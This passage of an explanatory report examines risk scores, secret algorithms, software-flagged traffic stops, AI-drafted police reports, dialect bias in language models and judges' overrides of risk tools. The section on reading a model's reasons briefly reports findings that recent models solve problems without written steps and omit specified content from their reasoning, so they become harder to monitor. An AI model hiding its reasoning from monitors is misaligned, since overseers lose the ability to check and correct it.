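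The ruling's weakest claim is that Loomis could challenge the score by checking the answers. He could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but not how much they had raised his score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described the same problem in the case of Glenn Rodríguez, whom a New York parole board refused to release in 2016 despite his strong record of rehabilitation. Rodríguez found a mistake in the answers on his COMPAS form, but without the weights he could not show how much it had affected his score. Even correct answers can produce a wrong score, as the Dutch probation service found with OxRec.

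The warnings do little to help a judge, who still does not know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or as a 4. The ban on using a score as the deciding factor is also hard to enforce. The judge in this case said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, but nobody can test that. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

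In the court's defence, judges who rely on intuition don't publish how they weigh each factor either, and the court points out that officials often make such decisions without any tested facts. But a judge has to give reasons, which a higher court can review.

Even partial disclosure can help a defendant challenge a score. As Brookings notes, Loomis could object to the use of gender only because he knew it was an input. The court rejected his argument because including gender made the scores more accurate, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

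### Access to source code

Later American disputes over secret software have often concerned programs that analyse mixtures of DNA from several people. These programs produce evidence of guilt rather than forecasts, but defendants face the same claim of trade secrecy.

In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's laboratory to show a defence expert the source code of its program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The expert found that the program discarded some of the data in a way the laboratory had not disclosed. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant's experts access to the code of TrueAllele, a commercial program with about 170,000 lines, under an order protecting the company's secrets. But in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction based on TrueAllele even though the defence had not seen the code. One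 reason was that the program's developer had testified and the defence could question him. Access to the code can therefore depend on the state where a defendant is prosecuted.

Even a defendant who wins access may struggle to use 170,000 lines of code. The opinion article *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* argues that publishing source code is generally neither sufficient nor necessary. It puts more weight on a description of the method that judges and defendants can follow, and on independent tests of whether the program performs as its developer claims. The article also rejects the vendors' complaint that disclosure would discourage innovation. It accepts secret formulas for recommending films but not for decisions about liberty, and advises governments to require disclosure in their purchasing rules.

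That would remove the obstacle for new tools. For tools already in use, a court can order disclosure to a defendant's expert and bar the expert from sharing the formula with competitors, as in *Pickett*. To check a short regression formula, the expert would need to see only a page or two.

### Versions nobody kept and tools nobody tested

An expert with the formula may still be unable to recalculate an old score, because doing so requires the answers that staff entered and the version of the formula in use that day. For COMPAS, it also requires the norm group in use at the time, because the decile depends on it. An agency can fairly easily prevent this problem by saving the answers, date, version number and result for every score, and by keeping each old version in working order.

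Chicago's police did not test most versions of a model that estimated who was likely to be involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. They spent more than $3.8 million on the models over ten years, according to *Layered Opacity* (Winters, 2022), and officers began to cite the scores in arrest reports to justify arrests. In 2020 the city's inspector general found that neither the police nor the RAND Corporation, the research organisation hired to evaluate the project, had evaluated versions 2 to 5. Someone whose arrest report cited a score from version 3 therefore could not have found out how accurate it was. The inspector general also found that the police had not properly trained the staff who gathered information for the models. RAND's evaluations concluded that the project's original list did not effectively predict who would be involved in gun violence, and the police began to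 phase out the models in 2019.

Chicago's spending suggests that agencies sometimes pay to develop a tool but not to check it. Vendors can make this worse because, as Winters points out, they often hide a tool's details from the agency that buys it as well as from the public. The court in Loomis said that places using risk tools must have the capacity to maintain them and monitor their accuracy. A small county that cannot afford its own statistician could share one with its neighbours or pay for an outside audit. California requires audits of pretrial tools every three years.

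### Traffic stops that software prompts

A driver whom police stop because of a software flag may not know there is anything to check. In November 2025, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) described a secretive US government programme that tracks millions of drivers. Cameras record licence plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on where they came from, where they went and which route they took. Federal agents may then ask local police to stop the car. The officer finds a minor traffic violation to justify the stop, such as a missed turn signal or a hanging air freshener, and the driver never hears about the flag.

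In March 2022, a sheriff's deputy near San Antonio, Texas, stopped Alek Schott, who was driving home to Houston from a business trip. Federal agents had noticed that he had spent one night near the Mexican border. The deputy, Joel Babb, said Schott had drifted out of his lane, but Schott's dashcam showed that he had not, according to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026). Officers held Schott for more than an hour and searched his truck, but found nothing.

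Schott learned about the surveillance only by suing. On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable. Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation had not happened and that the stop came from a county policy or custom. The verdict therefore does not settle whether police may stop a driver solely because software flagged them. It is also unclear how much of a role software played in selecting Schott. The algorithm flags unusual routes for agents to inspect, but agents also swap tips with deputies in group chats.

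Babb may not have known either. He testified that federal agents watched travel patterns using licence plate scans and other technology, and added, "I just know that they have a lot of toys over there". An immigration officer gave similar testimony in Oregon about ELITE, a program that scores how likely a person is to be at an address. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that the officer had relied on ELITE for a raid but did not know what data its recommendation was based on.

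Local police can buy similar software. Stanley (2025) reported in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* that in July 2025 the licence plate company Flock was offering to flag suspicious movement patterns. Police have long used licence plate readers to find stolen cars and known suspects, but flagging movement patterns creates suspicion of people nobody was looking for.

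*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) recounts the experience of Grace Knowles, who, unusually, learned why she had been stopped. In September 2025 an officer pulled her over on a road trip from New Orleans to Florida, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He then told her that he worked with the FBI and that her plate showed suspicious travel patterns. He also thought she was lying about New Orleans, because the system had no record of her car there, until she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. The story rests on her account alone, and it is unclear whether an algorithm or the officer judged her route suspicious. But it shows how an officer can take a gap in the data as evidence that a driver is lying, and the driver can correct that mistake only if the officer mentions it.

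The Border Patrol's parent agency has defended the secrecy by telling Texas officials that releasing records about the programme would help people "avoid detection" and endanger officers. The argument has some force for flags based on routes, because a smuggler who learned that the software looks for overnight trips to the border could stay a second night or change cars. It is much weaker for risk scores based on age and past convictions, which a defendant cannot change. If defendants come to court because they learn that missed hearings raise their scores, they are doing what the court wants. People who knew how COMPAS weights interview answers could lie more effectively, but staff can check many of the answers against records.

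Even for route flags, the risk of evasion does not justify hiding everything from everyone, because a judge could examine the reason for a stop in private afterward. But officials have sometimes prevented such a review. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its cameras. Babb testified that in his reports he referred to federal tips only with the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge".

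The agency could also publish how often its flags lead to a discovery without revealing any camera or route. The existing figures are anecdotal. One former agent claimed an 85% success rate at finding contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official knew of no seizure based on travel patterns alone. After searching Schott's truck, Babb remarked that officers find nothing "nine times out of 10".

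Babb's figure would not prove that the software was bad. Suppose it scans a million vehicles, of which 1,000 carry contraband, and flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It then flags 800 smugglers and 9,990 other drivers, so 93% of searches find nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what those 9,990 drivers go through. But if officers write in the official report only that the driver drifted out of a lane, even the agency may be unable to count how many flags were wrong.

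## What changes when police and courts use language models?

The deputy who stopped Alek Schott in Texas decided for himself what to leave out of his report. In some American police departments, a language model now writes the first draft of reports. A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it writes an answer one piece at a time. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers.

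Most risk scores take a handful of facts and return a number. A language model accepts any text, so every phrase in a police file can affect the output, including slang and spelling mistakes. It can also return any text, which makes its errors harder to count. An auditor can check a risk score against later arrests, but no recorded outcome shows whether an interview summary was right.

Nobody has read all the text that language models learn from, and some kinds of writing are very rare in it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections.

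The same question can also get different answers, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. If the model gives candidate word i a score of s_i, the chance of picking it is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The temperature, T, controls how random a language model's answers are. Suppose a model asked about an appeal has an 80% chance of answering "uphold" and a 20% chance of answering "reverse" when T is 1. Lowering T to 0.7 changes the chances to 88% and 12%, and lowering it to 0.3 makes them 99% and 1%. The answers become more consistent, but not more likely to be correct.

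Finally, the supplier can replace the model, so a police force that tests a language model this year may be using a different one next year under the same product name. The Dutch probation service, by contrast, used the same faulty formula for seven years, so inspectors could still test it.

### Uses in late 2026

The best-documented police use of language models is drafting reports. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of departments in Michigan that use them this way, and police in Fresno, California, do too. Atkinson and Casagrande's review found that models are used in courts to transcribe and summarise conversations.

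Some judges use language models as assistants, often ones their court has not chosen. According to Lawfare, American judges can avoid the most advanced models, experiment through personal accounts on consumer terms, or use whatever AI comes with their legal research software. When judges use personal accounts, the court may have no record of what they asked or which model they used.

Letting a model decide cases is still a proposal. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, imagine models resolving minor disputes under mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) discusses a more modest role, in which software would flag decisions that depart from the usual pattern so the judge could reconsider them before passing sentence.

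### Police reports written from sound

The most popular report-drafting product is Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and turns the transcript into a draft narrative. The officer then corrects and adds to the draft before submitting it as the official report.

Draft One works from audio, so its draft can miss anything nobody spoke about, such as a man raising his empty hands. The audio also doesn't record what the officer was thinking. The legality of a search often depends on what the officer noticed beforehand, so he has to add that part himself. He may also struggle to separate his own memory from a fluent account he has just read.

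Some mistakes are easy to spot. Techdirt reports that a report-writing program in Heber City, Utah, produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog. An officer is much more likely to miss the mistake if a draft attributes one brother's statement, "I hit him first," to the other brother.

The most reliable way to check the report is to replay the recording, but this can take more time than the software saves. Suppose an officer spends 40 minutes at a call and would need 30 minutes to write it up. If the software halves the writing time, he saves 15 minutes, but watching the whole recording would take 40.

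Axon claims that Draft One halves the time officers spend writing reports, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, as suggesting that it could free up 25% of an officer's time. Both claims could be true only if officers spent half their working time writing reports.

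The independent evidence is less favourable. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after it saved no time in a three-month trial. In a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, published in 2024, the criminologist Ian Adams and his colleagues found that AI assistance made no significant difference to writing time. Later versions may be faster, but departments that buy the software to save time have little evidence beyond the company's claims that it will.

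There is even less evidence on accuracy. No independent study seems to have measured how often the drafts contain errors, or how many of those errors officers correct. A department could measure both by comparing a sample of first drafts with the recordings and the final reports, if it has kept the drafts.

### Who wrote which sentence?

Axon's Draft One does not log which words in a police report came from the software and which from the officer, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. After examining public records from several police agencies, EFF concluded that Axon seemed to have deliberately designed the product to avoid audits, Techdirt's *Axon’s Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025) reports. The records can't prove Axon's motive, but the missing log is a problem even if it wasn't deliberate.

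Suppose a report includes the claim that a suspect clenched his fists before an officer struck him. If the officer added that claim, it is his testimony, and a lawyer can question him about what he saw. If it was already in the draft and nobody on the recording mentioned fists, the software made it up and the officer failed to notice. The final report reads the same either way. Even if the defence has the recording, when the camera was pointing elsewhere, only the first draft can show whether the claim came from the officer or the software.

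An error of this kind can affect criminal charges. Supporters of regulation, quoted in an analysis for the California Legislature, say that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when they file charges and do no investigation of their own.

Utah and California passed the first two state laws on the subject in 2025. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that generative AI wrote in whole or in part, and the officer must certify that he checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires disclosure and the officer's verification. KVPR (2025), a public radio station in Fresno, reports that the notice must appear on every page. California also goes further than Utah in these ways:

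- The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- It must identify the person who created the report and the footage or audio behind it.
- The vendor may not sell or share the information that police give the software.

EFF wrote that police using Draft One would have to get Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves or stop using it.

A law firm's guide, *SB 524*, explains that the California law applies when AI automatically drafts a narrative from body or vehicle cameras or from an officer's dictation. It may therefore not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a report. A signature doesn't show how carefully the officer read the draft, but a defence lawyer who obtains the draft can see what the officer changed. If there are no changes to a long report about a confused struggle, the lawyer has a good reason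 to ask whether the officer checked it.

### The same words in two dialects

A draft can also misrepresent what someone said. In African American English, "he be at the shop" means that he is usually there. If a model rewrites this as "he is at the shop", a statement about his habits becomes one about where he is now. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is about this kind of unannounced rewriting.

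Even a model that understands the words may judge speakers differently because of their dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested twelve versions of five older language models, the newest being GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They also tested the models on unpaired tweets in the two dialects.

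The researchers then described to the models a trial in which the tweet was the only evidence, without mentioning the defendant's race. For an unspecified crime, the models gave conviction a higher probability than acquittal in 68.7% of cases with tweets in African American English and 62.1% with tweets in standard English. In a second test, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder. The models gave a death sentence a higher probability than a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

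A tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of a crime, so any difference in the results for the paired tweets must come from the dialect. In a real trial, fingerprints or witnesses might matter so much more that dialect made no difference, so the percentages cannot predict how many people a model would wrongly convict. They do show that dialect can act as a proxy for race. Software that hides references to race in prosecution files could leave the dialect in a suspect's quoted words.

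Asking a model directly about race would not have revealed its bias against people who write in African American English. GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans were all positive, including "intelligent" and "ambitious", but its strongest associations with people who wrote in the dialect were all negative, including "suspicious" and "aggressive". Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with an earlier model that had not been trained on human ratings. The training had made the open stereotypes more positive but had no clear effect on the hidden ones.

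### Does the dialect penalty persist?

Dialect affects newer models' judgments, at least those about character. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both dialects, with the same content, and asked the models yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average change in "yes" answers when a text was in African American English.

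| Question | Change in percentage points | Models with a change in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message credible? | −14 | 14 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 | 19 of 19 |

The last two rows matter most for police work, where a model might summarise a witness statement or describe an argument, and where a witness's dialect should not make anyone believe them less.

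Törnberg also asked the models whether the speaker had been in prison, the question in his study closest to criminal justice. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, answered yes for none of the standard texts and 22% of the dialect texts. In a separate experiment that changed only the person's first name, typically Black names changed the answers about prison by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and only 6 of the 19 models shifted in that direction. An auditor who tested the models with names alone could easily miss the effect of dialect.

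The size of the gaps may depend partly on the method. Törnberg systematically added features of the dialect to standard texts, possibly more than people normally use, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that more features produced stronger stereotypes. Törnberg also gave the models ten texts at a time, usually in a mix of both dialects. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three models on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets and found larger gaps when a model was given both versions together than when it rated them separately. In police work, asking a model which of two witnesses seems more credible could be riskier than asking about each one alone.

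Kondapally and colleagues also retrained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gap for several traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared tweets side by side.

None of these newer studies repeated the questions about conviction and the death penalty or covered the models released in late 2026. Current models probably show some dialect effect in legal judgments, but its size is unknown.

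### A language model as an appeal judge

Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o on a task that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had already done for the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The task concerned a general's appeal against his conviction for aiding war crimes. The main legal question was whether he could be guilty if he had not specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

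The experiment had four versions. The general either showed remorse and later worked for reconciliation or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal, and an earlier ruling supported either upholding his conviction or reversing it. Each person decided one version, and GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. The table shows how often the people and GPT-4o upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

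| Earlier ruling supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

The defendant's character, which had no legal bearing on the appeal, influenced the judges but not the students or GPT-4o. The percentages for judges are rough because only about eight judges saw each version of the case. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly, but this is too favorable, since the model upheld the conviction in 38 of 50 runs even when the earlier ruling supported reversal. They suspect that it had learned that most appeals fail.

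Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge. They argue that its decisions resembled the students', so anyone who prefers it must also think that students judge better than professionals. But students could be better on this question, where experience seems to have let sympathy influence the professionals, without being better judges in general. Posner and Saran accept that there is no objective standard for deciding who judged better. Researchers could test a bail algorithm against missed court dates, but no later event shows whether an appeal was decided correctly.

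Small changes in the instructions had unexpected effects. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, sympathy still made no significant difference, but the effect of precedent disappeared. When they asked it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, precedent mattered more and the defendant's character began to matter too. They consider this closer to how a human judge decides. By their account, however, the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic man, while the judges did the opposite.

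The choice of model and temperature also mattered. In 12 of 14 repetitions with other models or temperatures, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But GPT-4.1 tended to go against precedent at a temperature of 0.7 and followed it at 1.0. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, while Gemini 3 Pro did not. A court could not rely on a test of one model once the supplier switched to another.

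Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o ignored sympathy because it received summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out the relevant details. This is doubtful, because those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

Other experiments also found that models show some human biases more strongly than people do and others less strongly. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* compared several models with human benchmarks. The models were less prone to the halo effect, in which one good quality improves the judgment of everything else about a person, but more prone to the virtuous victim effect, a tendency to see people as morally better because someone has wronged them. Results also varied between runs, and the researchers advise against using the models to assist judges yet. *LLMs on Trial* (2025)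 found that one small model's judgments shifted with the defendant's sexual orientation and the victim's education.

### Reading the model's reasons

GPT-4o gave orderly reasons for its decisions, but orderly reasons can leave out what affected the result. It cited precedent in 99% of its decisions, compared with 61% for the judges. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did. No judge mentioned sympathy, and neither did GPT-4o in the scholar's role, even though the defendant's character had affected its answers in that role.

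Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in the Institute's tests, recent models solved harder problems without writing out the steps and were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. A court that wanted to know whether a defendant's dialect had affected an answer would learn more from a test than from the model's written reasoning. It could put the statement into standard English, run the model many times on both versions and compare the results.

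## Do judges and officers correct a score's mistakes?

Officials often defend an imperfect tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, as the Home Office did for face search and the Dutch probation service did for OxRec. This defence works only if people can tell a wrong score from a right one. A judge may accept a wrong score unchecked, which is called automation bias, or dismiss a right score and lose whatever the tool could have added.

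Agencies that keep good records know how often staff override a score, meaning they decide against its recommendation. But agencies can't detect either failure from that rate alone. The invented probation score from the first section, with its threshold at 40%, was correct for 66 of 100 clients. Suppose three officers, Ana, Ben and Cal, each override it for 20 of the 100.

| | Overrides of a right score | Overrides of a wrong score | Correct final decisions |
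|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 20 | 86 |
| Ben | 20 | 0 | 46 |
| Cal | 13 | 7 | 60 |

All three agree with the score 80% of the time. Ana corrects most of its mistakes, and Ben only adds new ones. Cal does about as well as someone who disagreed with the score on 20 clients picked at random, which is worse than leaving the score alone. An officer who had never seen the score could also reach the same conclusion 80% of the time. To find out what a score changes, researchers have to compare people who saw it with people who did not.

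### The trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed such a comparison for the PSA, the points-based pretrial tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang et al., 2020) describes it as the first randomised trial of how a risk score affects real judges' decisions. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge at the first hearing received a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout gave the PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation for or against cash bail, which is money a person must deposit to be released. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's job, family and time in the area.

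The interim results cover 1,891 people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations in both groups.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both against cash bail | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the PSA for cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
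| Only the judge for cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation agreed with it in about three-quarters of cases. Little of that agreement can be attributed to deference, because judges who had not seen the recommendation still made the decision it recommended in 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report the 70% as the rate at which judges followed the PSA.

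It is harder to find out whether the changed decisions were better, because nobody knows how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem. The table uses the interim counts of new offences that Imai and colleagues published.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, no new offence | 52.4% | 53.1% |
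| No cash bail, new offence | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The second row shows that false negatives, people who avoided cash bail and then had a new offence on record, fell by about 1 point. The third row includes the false positives, people who faced cash bail needlessly, but mixes them with people who would have offended without it. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, the share who would not have offended without bail should be about the same in both. The share whom judges correctly spared bail rose by 0.7 points, so the share who faced it needlessly must have fallen by about the same amount. Together, the two kinds of error fell by a little under 2 points.

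By the same calculation, errors rose by a little under 1 point for missed court dates and about 2 points for violent offences. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and a more elaborate version of this method, found no statistically significant change for any of the three outcomes. A trial of this size could still miss an improvement or deterioration of a few points.

Imai and colleagues also found hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, which widened an existing gap between the sexes. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

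The final results were similar. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that decisions moved modestly towards the PSA's recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new offences, 55% had to post cash bail when the PSA was available and 42% when it was not. But 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group had a new offence on record. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

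Poor use of the score is only one possible reason. People with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates in Dane County, so Danser and colleagues suspect that the PSA did not separate risky from safe defendants well there. They also estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. If that is right, even perfect predictions used by perfect judges could have prevented few offences.

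### Would the score have done better alone?

No defendant in the trial had bail set by simply following the PSA, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could compare its recommendations with what judges did. In the group without printouts, the PSA recommended cash bail for 195 people for whom judges did not set it, and the researchers know how these people behaved. Judges also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the PSA did not recommend it, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without it. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible results of always following the PSA.

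The PSA alone would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the judges did, especially on people who were not white, and it is not clear that it would have overlooked fewer risky people. When the risk is a missed court date, the judges' unaided decisions are better than the PSA's if a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as harmful as overlooking a risky person. When the risk is a violent offence, the judges' decisions are better even if a needless bail order is only about a third as harmful.

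Some of these errors may come from the county's table of recommendations rather than the PSA's points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judges', and it made more errors overall.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence that seeing the PSA's recommendations helped judges reject the wrong ones, either in cases where it recommended cash bail or in cases where it did not. The judges' advantage over the PSA therefore does not mean that they overrode it skilfully.

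Utah's judges were harsher than the PSA recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files before any hearing. When they did not see the PSA, they set cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases. When they saw it, they did so in 46.1%, and total agreement rose from 42% to 48%. Utah's judges agreed with the PSA far less often than Wisconsin's, but seeing it changed the agreement rate by about 6 points in both states. An observer who knew only that judges who saw the PSA agreed with it 48% of the time in Utah and 76% in Wisconsin would probably have concluded that Wisconsin's judges relied on it much more.

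Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on a value judgement about how harmful cash bail is. Decisions made with the PSA were more lenient, so they look better the more harm one attributes to bail. *Triage Score* points out that a risk score does not show whether bail would change a defendant's behaviour, so a judge may be right to treat two people with the same score differently.

### Why Virginia's judges departed from the score

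In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and of sex offences. For nonviolent offenders, a low score came with a recommendation against jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just above and just below the cut-off for this recommendation. These people pose almost the same risk, so a sharp difference in their sentences must come from the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. However, judges still locked up more than half of all the people who received the recommendation.

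Stevenson and Doleac also compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders the scheme did not cover as a control group. Judges gave longer sentences to nonviolent offenders with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, and the overall use of jail and prison stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if this shift had put riskier people behind bars. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

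Age explains part of the disappointing result. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending and raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less culpable. After courts began using the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, and their sentences rose by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

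A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score from jail may believe the score but think that jail would be undeserved. Such an override is not a disagreement about risk, and Stevenson and Doleac warn that studies which count it as a prediction error may exaggerate how badly judges predict, and so how much an algorithm could improve on them.

Race is harder to defend as a reason for overriding a score. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts where scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. Judges may have known relevant facts that the researchers did not, but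 prejudice in overrides would be expected to produce the same pattern.

The guidelines used sex offenders' risk scores only to permit longer sentences for those at high risk, but average sentences for sex offenders fell. Judges told the researchers in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a second opinion to cite if someone they had sentenced leniently reoffended. If so, the scores affected sentences by reducing the blame a judge could face, whether or not judges learned anything from them about the offender.

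The Virginia scores would have been of limited help even to a judge who wanted to use them purely as predictions, because under ideal conditions a model could explain less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it would also have slightly increased reoffending. Legislators who mainly wanted fewer people in prison might have accepted the longer sentences and the additional reoffending.

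### Some judges override well

Averages across a whole court can hide large differences between judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined 62 judges who made pretrial decisions with an algorithm's recommendation. Because the court assigned cases at random, the researchers could compare how well each judge's overrides turned out. A minority of the judges did better than the algorithm.

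To find out how, Angelova and colleagues searched case reports for facts the algorithm did not use, such as aggravating circumstances and homelessness. They then trained a model to imitate the judges. Adding these facts improved its predictions of the skilled judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions, which suggests that only the skilled judges used the facts consistently. Skilled judges were much less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The less skilled judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well.

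So both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only one group picked out the useful parts. The evidence suggests this explanation but, with so few judges, doesn't prove it. Still, it shows why having more information than the algorithm doesn't guarantee that a judge will decide better.

Judges' overrides seem to have undermined a reform in Kentucky, which introduced a pretrial risk tool partly to reduce the use of money bail. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises evidence that judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in pretrial release grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. Part of such a gap can arise if judges in counties with more Black defendants override more often for everyone. Defendants would be treated unequally either way, and retraining the formula would not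 remedy either cause. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

### What laboratory studies add

Researchers can control what people see much more closely in an experiment than in a court. They usually recruit members of the public online, show them short descriptions of defendants and pay them for accurate predictions. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw an algorithm's score predicted better than those who did not, and had fewer false positives for both Black and white defendants. But they still did considerably worse than the algorithm alone, and its advice affected their predictions for high-risk defendants unequally by race. People using an algorithm may therefore treat defendants unequally even if the algorithm treats them equally.

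In another 2019 experiment, by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. As in the field trials, the low figure might mean that participants were stubborn, or that they had already reached the same answer as the algorithm.

Judges may not respond in the same way as participants in these experiments. Participants typically have the same few facts as the algorithm, so they have no extra information that could justify an override. The experiments can show people making a good prediction worse, but give them little chance to improve one. Judges have more information, much of it irrelevant. They also have to apply the law and may worry about public criticism, whereas participants only have to predict. Some experiments tell participants after each case whether they were right, which judges rarely learn so quickly,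 if at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people predicted considerably worse in studies without this feedback.

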